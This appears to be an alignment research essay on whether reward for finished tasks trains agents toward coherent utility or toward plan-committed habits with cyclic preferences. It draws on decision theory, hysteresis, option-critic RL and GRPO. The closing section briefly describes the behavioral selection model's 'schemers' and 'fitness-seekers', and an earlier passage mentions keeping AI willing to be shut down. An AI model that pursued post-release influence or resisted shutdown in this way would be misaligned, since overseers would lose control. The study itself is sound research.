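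The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested a rule under which the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. The agent would then keep the original cached version. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this rule can make the agent miss improvements. Suppose that rewriting the original as plain code would make possible an improved cached version, with scores of 9 and 3. The agent would refuse the first rewrite because plain code is not better than what it has.

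Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out any sequence that ends in a worse result than another available sequence, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. When the slower cached version is available, the agent rules it out and chooses between the original cached version and the plain one. When the improved cached version is available, the agent rules out the original and chooses between the improved version and the plain one. It avoids the loss in the first case and the missed gain in the second without ranking fast code against simple code.

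An agent that can look ahead never has to act against a preference to follow this rule. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw that both later options were worse than X would have taken X. The proof requires that the agent know which offers are coming and that its strict preferences be transitive. It fails for cyclic preferences, because Z can be worse than Y, and Y worse than X, without Z being worse than X.

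Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley replies that they can still plan by treating an uncertain later offer as a lottery, although their plans will then be only as good as their forecasts.

Sami Petersen has proved a more general result. At each choice point, his agent considers the plans that are acceptable given everything still available, and discards any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. This agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even in decisions with chance events. Its preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference, so the theorem does not cover the agent with plans A, B and C.

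Wentworth and Petersen disagree about whether an agent that follows a commitment rule ends up with complete preferences in practice. Wentworth argues that once the agent has settled on a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, and that this later behavior is what matters for keeping an AI system willing to be shut down. Petersen replies that an arbitrary choice does not bind the next one. An agent that picks the plain version today may pick the improved cached version tomorrow from the same set of options. Wentworth describes consistency within an episode, which Petersen argues does not imply consistency across contexts.

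Unforeseen options complicate Petersen's reply. If new options appear partway through, the agent may have to choose one way between options it does not rank in order to avoid a loss. Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the agent's options fall into groups, and it can compare options within a group but not across groups, it always remains free to choose among the best options of the different groups.

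Wentworth also argues that, although a short-sighted agent cannot plan around later offers, a designer or a training process that covers many episodes can fix the agent's choices in advance, and may do best by giving it complete preferences. Thornley tests this with arithmetic. Suppose that in half of all episodes, choosing plain code leads to an offer of an improved cached version, and in the other half, choosing the cache leads to an offer of an improved plain version. If the agent chooses the cache with probability p, the chance that it misses an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so a fixed preference gains nothing.

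If the split is 60 to 40 instead, the chance of missing an improvement is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. It is lowest when p is 0, so training would push the agent to choose plain code every time. Real training tasks are unlikely to be perfectly balanced, which is a good reason to expect training to fill some of the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. The argument is weaker for agents that look ahead, because an agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows all the offers would never miss an improvement, while the agent with the fixed preference still misses one 40% of the time. The preference that training fixes would also depend on the mix of tasks, and a different mix could have fixed the opposite one.

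### Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice

Gustafsson examines six accounts of how an agent could be resolute and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. He wants to establish which preferences are rational, which is a separate question from what training would produce. Some of his objections bear on the training question much more than others.

On one account, the agent follows its plan even when, all things considered, it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson considers this irrational. The plan may have looked better than no plan when the agent adopted it, but once the agent is tempted, deviating serves its ends better. This may be a fair criticism of the agent's reasoning, but it is no reason to expect training to remove the habit. In the worked example, the agent scores 1 because it keeps working on A while preferring B.

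On another account, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so it no longer wants to deviate from the plan. Rabinowicz attributes this view to McClennen's 1990 book. Gustafsson replies that if an agent needs new preferences to escape exploitation, the old ones still look irrational, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." This objection matters for training, because if commitment works by changing preferences, then U4 is partly right and reward does change what the agent wants. But the change only needs to last as long as the plan. An agent that prefers A while working on A, and B while working on B, has a new ranking for each assignment, and no single utility function over the three designs fits them all.

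A plan might also remove the agent's ability to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can still break the plans they make. He adds that binding oneself would be an extra option that was not in the original decision problem, and an exploiter could charge for it. Rabinowicz disagrees that resolute choice changes the problem, because a resolute agent still makes a fresh decision at every step. Developers can easily make software unable to deviate, though. Wang and colleagues' penalty on words such as "alternatively" was a mild version of this, and the program around a model could refuse to open a second plan until the first had finished or failed. This changes the decision problem, but a developer who wants finished tasks has no reason to object.

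Two of the accounts rely on the agent's wish to be steadfast. In the first, this wish is a second-order preference, above the agent's ordinary ones. Gustafsson replies that anything the agent cares about belongs in its overall preferences. In the second, the agent treats "A, as planned" as a different outcome from A. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything now, and that caring about it is like caring about a sunk cost.

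For trained agents, this kind of account makes coherence too easy to achieve. Gustafsson observes elsewhere in the book that without limits on how finely outcomes may be divided, any sequence of choices could count as rational. The committed agent with cyclic preferences would then maximize some utility function over its own history, and U6 would be true of it even if it pursued no unified goal. The claim that training produces coherent utility is informative only if outcomes are things like which design the agent delivers.

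On the remaining and most modest account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This does not help with cyclic preferences, because there the agent does prefer to deviate. If rationality required following the plan in this way, though, it would block Gustafsson's money pump against incomplete preferences. Gustafsson objects that it is hard to see why deviating would be irrational when the agent has no preference either way. Even if he is right, sticking to the plan is still permissible, and training could reinforce the habit if it avoids losses.

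Two of Gustafsson's background assumptions also apply poorly to training. He assumes that what is rational at a choice point depends only on the options the agent can still reach. A trained policy responds to everything the agent has observed, including its own earlier steps, so it can treat the same remaining options differently depending on how the agent reached them. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in any possible situation, however unlikely, and he says his argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. Training responds only to losses that occur in training episodes and affect the score. If the agent loses nothing by swapping plans in scored episodes, the 0.3 it would otherwise lose in each cycle never lowers its reward.

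## When sticking to a plan is what a utility maximizer would do

A defender of coherent utility could object that the contrast with plan commitment is false, because maximizing expected utility can itself lead an agent to stick to a plan. An agent that changes plans usually has to work out a new one and may lose part of what it has done. An expected utility maximizer would take this into account, so it would often continue with a plan that it would not choose if it were starting afresh.

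The objection is right about what a utility maximizer would do. But if plan-committed agents and utility maximizers both persist, persistence alone is no evidence for either. We might tell them apart by whether an agent becomes more or less persistent as the advantages and disadvantages of persisting change.

### The simplest switching rule

Suppose an agent has n steps left. Its current plan earns v per step, an alternative would earn v + g per step, and switching reduces its total by c. Staying earns nv and switching earns n(v + g) − c, so the agent should switch only if ng is greater than c.

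With c = 3 and g = 0.5, the agent should switch only when more than 6 steps remain. With 10 steps left, switching gains 5 and loses 3. With 4 steps left, switching gains only 2, so the agent would end up with less if it switched. It should stay with its plan even though it knows the other one is better, which an observer might call stubborn.

The right switching margin is always 3 in total value. With n steps left, that is c/n per step, or 0.3 with 10 steps left, 0.75 with 4 and 3 on the last step. A maximizer therefore needs a larger per-step gain to switch as the deadline approaches. An agent with a fixed margin of 0.5 per step would be too reluctant to switch early in the task and too willing near the end.

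Under outcome reward, the loss from switching plans depends mostly on slack, as does the loss from thrashing. Suppose a coding agent whose only goal is a high score has used 20 of its 100 steps. It would need almost no reason to switch from a 30-step repair to another of the same length, but it would refuse to abandon an 85-step repair unless it was likely to fail.

### Why a maximizer sometimes waits

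The simple rule assumes that the better plan stays better. Suppose instead that before each new step there is a 10% chance that the advantage of 0.5 passes to the other plan. The expected advantage then shrinks by a fifth with every step, from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.32. Over an unlimited number of steps, it adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5. That is less than the switching cost of 3, so the agent should never switch, however many steps remain. If the chance of a reversal is 5%, the total is 5, and switching is worthwhile when at least 9 steps remain, compared with 7 if there are no reversals.

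Waiting can also be worthwhile when the agent is about to learn something. Suppose 10 steps remain and the alternative is equally likely to earn 1.5 more per step than the current plan or 0.5 less. The average gain is 0.5 per step, so an agent following the simple rule would switch. But a test will finish after the next step and reveal which case is true. An agent that switches now gains 12 in the good case. In the bad case it loses 6.5, made up of 3 for switching, 0.5 on the first step and 3 for switching back. Its average gain is 2.75. An agent that waits for the test gains 10.5 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of 5.25.

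When the difference in value between two plans rises and falls gradually, costs like these create a range in which the agent does best to keep its current plan, whichever that is. It switches only once the other plan is ahead by some amount.

Economists call this hysteresis, and developed the theory to explain how firms behave. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to invest until the price of a product is well above its long-run average cost, and stay in business through long periods of operating losses. Hsu and Chang (1991), in *Hysteresis and Asset Fixity under Uncertainty*, found the same effect in a model of farm investment, where continuing uncertainty widens the range of inaction because waiting has value. Stokey (2009), in *The economics of inaction*, describes the general pattern that people act rarely when acting has a fixed cost, and make large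 adjustments when they do act.

Inside this range, a coherent agent keeps whichever plan it started with. If it started with A, it chooses between keeping A and moving to B at a switching cost of 3, and if it started with B, it chooses between keeping B and moving to A at the same cost. One utility function can fit both choices, but an experimenter who overlooked the switching cost might think the agent incoherent because its preferences seem to depend on its starting point.

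### Repairing a damaged plan

The same reasoning applies to a plan that has partly failed. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent that can patch its plan, make a new one or give up. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm, and the paper is useful mainly for its mathematics.

In the model, damage is the share of the plan's actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. Patching costs more as damage grows and leaves a worse plan than a fresh start would. Replanning has a fixed cost but changes most of the plan. Each changed action may also carry a penalty, because other people have approved the plan or arranged their own work around it. The best policy is to patch when damage is below a threshold and replan above it, or give up if even a fresh plan is not worth its cost. With the cost functions that Tewari uses for his figures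 and no penalty for changed actions, the threshold is about 32% damage. A penalty of 0.25 per action raises it to about 65%.

When damage builds up over time, the agent can also carry on without revising. Tewari proves that if every revision has some minimum cost, and giving up is not already the best choice, the agent should ignore a range of small damage. He tested how this range changes in 25 randomly drawn versions of the model. Raising the fixed cost of revision widened it in 23 and narrowed it in none. More frequent disruptions widened it in 22, which he reports as a numerical pattern rather than a theorem. The tests involved no real agents.

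One of Tewari's results limits what the objection can show. If replanning uses no resources, changing actions carries no penalty, and the goal is still worth pursuing, the best policy is to replan at every disturbance. A maximizer sticks to a plan only because of these resource demands and penalties, so its commitment should weaken as language models make planning easier, while a trained habit could stay just as strong. Even if a coding agent can easily write a new plan, though, adopting it may take a lot of effort because the agent has to redo work.

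### Deliberation costs in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward, ran into the same problem when they tried to teach agents to act in longer stretches. They call a routine such as "walk to the next junction" an option. Each option has its own policy and a rule for when to stop. A higher-level policy picks an option and, when that option stops, picks again.

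In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents to learn their own options in Atari games. When trained only to maximize the game score, the agents soon learned options that stopped after every step. An agent can play optimally by choosing each move separately, so it did not need longer options to maximize its score. The agents were not necessarily thrashing, since an agent that reconsiders at every step can keep making the same choice.

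Harb and colleagues then subtracted a deliberation cost, η, from the agent's reward each time an option stopped. Let A be the advantage of continuing the current option over choosing afresh. Without the cost, training makes an option more likely to stop wherever A is negative. With the cost, it does so only where A + η is negative, meaning that continuing is worse by more than η. The deliberation cost therefore acts as a switching margin. It also favors long options, because an option that runs for ten steps incurs the cost only once.

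In the maze game Amidar, the agents trained with this charge kept an option along each corridor and stopped it at junctions, where they had a decision to make. The best setting raised the score from 512 to 880. The charge reliably made agents persist with an option, but persisting had erratic effects on scores in other games. On Hero, one setting raised the score from 2,625 to 20,100 and another reduced it to 0.

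Long commitments also have a drawback. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, an agent that must let each option finish cannot change course even when new observations make the option a poor choice. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (ICML 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for agents that plan with an imperfect model. Small errors in the model compound as an option runs, so the best time to stop depends on both the deliberation cost and the size of the errors.

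A simplified calculation, not taken from the ICML paper, shows the tradeoff. Suppose each decision lowers the agent's utility by 4, and errors from acting for L steps without another decision lower it by 0.25L per step. The total loss per step is 4/L + 0.25L. It is 4.25 if the agent decides at every step, falls to a minimum of 2 if it decides every 4 steps, and is back at 4.25 if it decides every 16, so neither constant reconsideration nor blind persistence is generally right. If each decision lowers utility by 16 instead of 4, the best interval rises to 8 steps.

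### How long agents should commit

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They tested both in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better because they wasted less time deliberating. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents could do better because they noticed sooner that a plan was no longer worth following. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't know that in advance.

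In recent experiments with language models, the best length of commitment also depended on the task. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, gave agents questions to answer by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. Some agents chose one query at a time. Others wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a query failed, which is the rule of reconsidering on proven failure. The two approaches were about equally accurate, but the agents with a complete plan used a third to a half as many tokens. Otani and colleagues limit this conclusion to well-defined tasks, and accept that planning one step at a time may be better when the agent has to explore or the environment keeps changing.

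*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could not see their whole environment. In one task, an agent had to find a coin in a building of nine rooms without a map. Aggressive agents guessed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin, while conservative agents planned only as far as they had seen. The two succeeded about equally often. When the aggressive agents received accurate statistics about which rooms tend to be adjacent, they called the language model about 40% less often than the conservative ones, but they also attempted more moves that failed. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and still had more failed moves.

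The conservative agents never received the statistics, so part of the 40% may come from better information rather than longer commitment. A utility maximizer would do what Huang and colleagues advise anyway, committing further ahead when failures do little harm and the available information is reliable, and looking more often when mistakes do a lot of harm.

An agent can also learn how long to commit to a plan. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose both its next actions and how many of them to carry out before looking again. Each episode allowed a limited number of planning rounds. For agents that always carried out the same number of actions, the best number was 3 in a sliding-tile puzzle and 8 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The trained model succeeded more often than the best of these agents in all seven settings, by 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points, and used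 fewer planning rounds. In the two puzzles, it looked more often when it was far from the solution and carried out longer runs of moves near the end.

The fixed agents may have been at a disadvantage because they used the same trained model as the adaptive agent, and that model had learned to act with variable timing. An agent can also look again without switching plans.

*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) found a similar pattern inside a small model that reasons without writing out its steps. One part of the model sets a subgoal for another part and keeps it for a fixed number of internal steps. On visual puzzles, the training error was 1.674 when the subgoal changed at every step, 1.640 with no subgoals and 1.544 when each subgoal lasted three steps. But five repeated runs of the three-step version averaged 1.595, and the worst reached 1.662, so its advantage over having no subgoals is less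 certain than it looks from the best result. Paglieri and colleagues also found that language-model agents can do worse when they plan before every action.

### Three signs that separate optimal persistence from a fixed habit

**The margin moves with the switching cost.** In the simplest example, halving the cost from 3 to 1.5 should make a maximizer willing to switch whenever more than 3 steps remain, and doubling it from 3 to 6 should raise that threshold to 12. An agent with a fixed habit would not adjust. An experimenter could test a coding agent by telling it in some runs that its unfinished work will be saved if it changes plans, and in others that the work will be deleted. A maximizer with a tight budget should switch more readily when the work will be saved.

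The agent that Li and colleagues trained would fail one version of this test because it never received its budget as an input, so it could not tell when planning rounds had become more plentiful. When Li and colleagues doubled the budget on short science tasks from 6 rounds to 12, a maximizer that knew about the change might have looked more often. Their agent did not know, yet it still beat the best fixed number of actions by 6 points. Training thus produced flexible, useful persistence without the agent weighing how scarce planning rounds were.

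Sensitivity to cost can itself be a habit, if the agent has learned to be patient in situations that resemble high-cost ones. The test is more informative when the costs are unlike any the agent encountered in training.

A utility maximizer ignores effort already spent and compares what it can still gain with the effort still required. If two agents each need 8 more steps to finish the same plan, they should make the same choice even if one has already spent 2 steps on it and the other 20. People often break this rule by sticking with a project because of what they have already put into it.

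The test is easy to get wrong because past effort usually changes the future too. An agent that has worked for longer may have good reason to continue because less work remains, or good reason to stop because it has learned that the task is harder than it looked. The experimenter has to keep the files, the remaining work and the evidence about difficulty the same, and vary only the record of past effort.

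*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) shows that a rule based on elapsed time can make agents persist for far longer than is useful. The paper compares several penalties for stopping an option, including one that depends on how long the option has already run and another that depends on how much better the option is than its best alternative. In a maze of four rooms, agents with the duration-based penalty kept each option for about 27 steps and took 69 steps to reach the goal. Agents with the value-based penalty kept each option for about 3 steps and reached the goal in 19. This is not the human error of honoring past effort, because the duration-based penalty falls as an option runs.

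Some of this literature uses "sunk cost" more loosely. *The Courage to Stop* applies the term to training procedures that run every episode to its end, even after it has become uninformative, and proposes a learned rule for stopping early. That waste comes from how researchers collect training data, so it is not evidence that the trained agent cares about past effort.

**The agent drops the plan when its goal loses value.** Suppose a coding agent is halfway through adding a cache when it learns that the team is deleting the module. A maximizer whose goal was a faster module would stop, because finishing would no longer achieve anything. An agent that never reconsiders would finish the cache. The experimenter needs to rule out other reasons to finish, since an agent that expects a grader to reward the cache anyway might sensibly continue.

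Ammoura and colleagues came close to this test. Their agents learned to steer a ball around obstacles to a target, which moved after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, agents with the value-based charge succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed charge and 15% for agents with the duration-based charge. Results varied widely among the ten runs of each method, and every run eventually recovered. The agents had to learn the new location by trial and error, so the experiment measures how quickly they relearned more than whether they would drop a plan once told it was pointless.

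Failing one of these tests is stronger evidence than passing it. An agent that ignores switching costs it knows about, continues a plan because of past effort, or finishes worthless work is probably not maximizing the value of the result. But an agent following any of several commitment rules described earlier would pass the third test even if its preferences were inconsistent.

### Optimal persistence with inconsistent preferences

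An agent with cyclic preferences could even pass all three tests. Suppose the agent with the three designs, which thrashed because it ignored the progress it lost by switching, now counts that loss correctly. It would accept a loss of up to 0.2 to get a design it preferred, so it refuses to switch when it would lose 0.3 and agrees when it would lose 0.1. It disregards past effort, and it abandons a design that nobody wants anymore. In any single choice between two designs, it behaves like a maximizer. But if each switch loses 0.1, it will still switch all the way around the cycle, taking that loss each time.

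Preferences that shift between episodes are even harder to detect in this way. Recall the agent that rated the cached version of a module 2 points above the plain one after running a benchmark, and 2 points below it after reading the code. Suppose it sees only the benchmark on Monday and only the code on Tuesday, and that each rewrite of the module loses it 1 point. On Monday it replaces the plain version with the cached one, losing 1 point to gain 2. On Tuesday it changes the module back, again losing 1 point for what it counts as a gain of 2. Each decision is optimal by that day's scores, and the agent would pass all three tests on both days. After two days the module is back to the plain version and the agent has lost 2 points.

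The switching rule allows this because it takes the gain, g, as given. It determines what an agent should do once it has valued its options, but it doesn't require the agent to value them the same way tomorrow.

Even skill at timing may not carry over from one task to another. Li and colleagues trained separate models for the puzzles, the household tasks and the science tasks. They also asked existing models to choose how many actions to take before looking again. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8% of Sokoban puzzles this way, against 43.8% with the best fixed number they tried. On short science tasks it scored 46.3%, against 58.2% with the best fixed number. If an agent can judge well when to reconsider in one task and badly in another, the good judgment is weak evidence about what it values across all tasks. Testing that would require offering the agent the same outcomes with the same penalties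 for switching in different episodes, and checking whether it ranks them the same way.

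## What reward for finished tasks can and cannot tell apart

The case for plan commitment depends on P3, the assumption that a committed agent with inconsistent preferences earns as much outcome reward on training tasks as an agent with a coherent utility function. If P3 holds, how training converts scores into changes in the policy determines whether it would tend to turn the first agent into the second.

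### How a score changes the policy

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some version of the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, and J(θ) is the average score of the policy they produce. The policy takes action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ) after history hₜ, which is everything the agent has observed so far. Changing θ in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) makes that action more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the episode scored than the policy usually scores on the same task. Training therefore makes actions more likely if they came from better-than-usual episodes and less likely if they came from worse ones.

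GRPO, a common method, estimates the usual score by running the same task several times and averaging the results. If six of eight attempts finish and score 1, and two fail and score 0, the average is 0.75. Each success then has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure has −0.75, before GRPO rescales them. According to *AgentOPSD* (2026), standard GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change, regardless of which designs the attempts produced.

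Suppose a policy behaves like the coherent agent in a fraction p of episodes and like the committed agent in the rest. If their average scores are R₁ and R₂, the policy's average score is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂, which changes at a rate of R₁ − R₂ as p increases. When the two agents have the same average score, that rate is zero, so reward doesn't push p up or down. The fraction can still drift because each update uses a small sample of episodes, but on average the drift favors neither agent.

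If an agent starts training with a coherent utility function, equal returns also create no pressure to make the agent less coherent.

### What the equal-return argument needs

The two agents have to earn the same reward on each kind of task, not just overall. If the coherent agent did better on tasks with novel obstacles and the committed agent did better on routine ones, a single policy could learn to behave like the coherent agent on the former and the committed agent on the latter.

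The score must also depend only on the result. Suppose both agents deliver the same code, but the coherent one first spends 2,000 tokens comparing designs. A penalty on token use would favor the committed agent, while a grader that read the agents' reasoning and penalized contradictions between projects would favor the coherent one.

When reward is neutral, the model that training starts from may decide the outcome. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that when scores are 0 or 1, of all the policies that always succeed, policy gradient converges to the one closest to the starting policy. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is small when two policies give similar probabilities to the same outputs. The proof assumes that any blend of two available policies is also available, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

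The policy closest to the starting policy that always succeeds is the starting policy with its failures removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Suppose the starting agent, given a module in design A, rewrites it as B 60% of the time, keeps A 20% of the time and thrashes until the budget runs out the other 20%. After training, it delivers B in 75% of episodes and A in 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. If the starting agent also favors rewriting B as C and C as A in the same way, those tendencies survive too, so training removes the thrashing but leaves the cycle intact.

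Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments support the general pattern, though they did not measure preferences. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on math, science questions or tool use, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its accuracy on the new task rose while its results on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy fixed answers, reached similar accuracy but caused much more forgetting. The difference came from training on the model's own attempts. It is not yet known whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

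It does not hold for every training method. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyzes a method in which a model also learns from its own attempts, but is trained to match the word-by-word predictions of a teacher that sees extra context. Matching the teacher can move the model further from its starting point than success requires. This might disrupt a preference cycle, but the analysis does not imply that a consistent ranking would replace it.

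### Why training may reach the habit first

The order in which training finds improvements also matters. Suppose success takes 10 uninterrupted steps, the budget allows no restart, and the agent switches plans with probability s before each of the last 9 steps. It then succeeds with probability (1 − s)^9.

| Chance of switching at each step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
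| 0.1 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

Training can reach the right value of s gradually, because every small reduction raises the success rate. Lowering s from 0.30 to 0.29 raises the rate from 4.0% to 4.6%, and lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the rate from 63% to 69%.

Learning would be slow at first. At s = 0.3, about 72% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so GRPO learns nothing from them. An average failed attempt contains about six decisions to stay and three to switch, and all nine get the same penalty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to actions, describes the same problem: one wrong tool call is penalized no more than each of the dozens of correct actions after it. But every successful attempt consists of nine decisions to stay, so over many attempts training favors staying.

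Training could also raise the success rate by removing a preference cycle that causes the switching. Within one context, reversing one preference is enough. If the agent with the three designs came to prefer C to A, it would rank C above B and B above A, and would stop switching once it reached C.

Coherent utility requires the same ranking in every context, which is harder to achieve. Training might reverse the preference between A and C in Python projects, but between A and B in Java projects. The agent would then rank C first in Python and A first in Java. Each repair stops the thrashing in its own kind of project, so making the two rankings agree would not raise the score. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle. If training picked one of these repairs at random in each of ten contexts, all ten would match about once in 20,000 cases. The real odds of a match are higher,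 perhaps much higher, because contexts that share a network are not independent.

A general tendency to stay with the current plan would help in all ten contexts at once. After training had lowered s to 0.001, repairing the cycle could raise the success rate by less than one percentage point.

This argument about learning dynamics is not a proof. It assumes that the network has something like a single general tendency to switch plans, and that training can adjust this tendency more easily than it can teach the network the same ranking in every situation. An agent might instead learn to stick with its plans in coding but keep switching in web research, or a single goal might be simpler to learn than a collection of habits. If training made the rankings consistent first, learning to stick with plans would earn little additional reward.

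### The scoring boundary

An action's consequences can affect how training treats it only if they fall within the scoring boundary. This boundary may differ from the point where developers say an episode ends. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as a game of chess, from the incentivized episode, the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences.

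Reversals between separately scored episodes can go unpenalized for either of two reasons. If each episode starts from a fresh copy of the code, rewriting a module on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's task. If the code carries over, Monday's rewrite may make Tuesday's task harder, but a low score on Tuesday changes only how likely the agent is to repeat what it did that day.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the second case with a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In each round, an agent could cooperate, which lowered its reward by 0.5 in that round and raised it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating gave an average reward of 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Agents trained with plain policy gradient on only the current round's reward learned to defect.

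With other training methods, effects on later rounds did influence what agents learned. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that trained a population of agents and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents in large populations then often learned to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate in three of five runs of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, even though it too counted only the current reward. An agent that usually cooperates mostly meets rounds that follow cooperation, so it overestimates how good cooperating is in any single round.

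Coding agents can write code that makes later tasks harder, and this doesn't show up when each task is scored separately. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that four coding agents' success rates fell by up to 13.1% when they built on agents' code instead of human code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that solved a task when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own, because it reused faulty logic it had written earlier. Neither is a case of inconsistent preferences, since an agent can make the same mistake consistently.

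### Moving the boundary outward

Shared memory can connect otherwise separate sessions. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) trained a model to maintain notes on a long series of conversations, first over 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. Part of the reward depended on how well another model could answer questions from the final notes, so the model could lose reward for deleting a fact in session 20 that it had saved in session 3.

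Longer chains make it harder to tell which action caused a failure. A wrong answer might come from a bad note, a later deletion or an error carried over from an earlier session. So Yan and colleagues also restored saved notes, reran a single session several times and compared the results. This gives a clearer signal, but it scores the notes straight after that session, so this part of the training again leaves out their effects on later sessions. *Learning to Remember* (2026) instead rewards each note-taking session partly by the average result of the question sessions that use the notes.

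Developers can also let reward from later attempts count toward earlier actions. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, a method in which an agent gets up to three attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failure. An action in the first attempt receives credit for that attempt's return, plus 0.6 times the second attempt's return and 0.6 squared, or 0.36, times the third's. If the factor of 0.6 were set to zero, an action would receive credit only for the attempt it was part of.

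In Minesweeper, LaMer succeeded on the first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best agent with ordinary training. Within three attempts, LaMer succeeded 74.4% of the time and the other agent 55.1%. LaMer had learned to give up some early success for more success later, as one would expect if training gives earlier attempts credit for rewards in later ones. Some of the later gain may come from practice at using reflections that the ordinary agent didn't have.

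*MAGE* (2026) goes further by rewarding each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. If an agent raises its score from 0.4 to 0.7 and then falls back to 0.4, the gain and the loss cancel out. That would penalize going in circles, but only when the score changes along the way. An agent could still switch back and forth between two designs with the same score without losing any reward.

With a wider boundary, a preference cycle can reduce reward even when the grader scores all the designs equally. Suppose a project has six sessions and a shared budget of 60 steps. Repairs take 8 steps per session, which leaves 12 spare steps for the whole project. Rewriting the module in another design takes 4 steps. An agent that goes around the cycle, rewriting once per session, needs 24 spare steps and runs out before finishing. A coherent agent that moves from A to B and then to C uses 8 and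 finishes.

But an agent with cyclic preferences would also finish, without using any of the spare steps, if it kept whatever design it found at the start of the project. Scoring the whole project turns six episodes into one long episode, and a longer commitment can earn the reward just as a short one did before. Nothing would require the agent to choose the same design in its next project.

The case for coherent utility is stronger when several copies of an agent have to agree without communicating. Suppose ten copies work on one codebase at the same time, each picks one of two date formats, and the project fails unless all ten match. If each choice depends on the wording of that copy's instructions and is effectively a coin flip, the project succeeds about 0.2% of the time. Committing to a format within each copy's own subtask doesn't help, so P3 fails here. Training would favor choosing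 date formats consistently across contexts, but a fixed convention would be enough for that and need not extend to anything else.

This pressure depends on scoring the project as a whole. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* predicts that training will involve more copies working on shared codebases, but that developers will probably calculate reward for each subtask because that gives less noisy feedback on particular actions. A copy would then lose reward if it spent effort helping the others. Scoring each subtask separately would also remove the reason to match the date formats, unless the subtask's own tests checked that they matched.

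### The behavioral selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which motivations training would favor. In this model, a cognitive pattern (a part of an AI's thinking that drives its actions) can cause itself to be selected. If the pattern leads to actions that earn reward, training strengthens it, and it is more likely to influence the AI's behavior after release.

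Mallen's later *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. Schemers want influence after release as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges pursue narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as pleasing the user or getting a test to pass. In the ideal case, all three behave the same way during training, but they may behave very differently afterward.

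The committed agent with cyclic preferences is best classified as a kludge. It finishes plans because finishing earned reward, and its rankings of the designs are left over from whatever shaped them before. An agent that maximizes its score in every context would be a fitness-seeker, with a coherent utility function over scores. Selection on behavior cannot distinguish the two agents if both finish every task.

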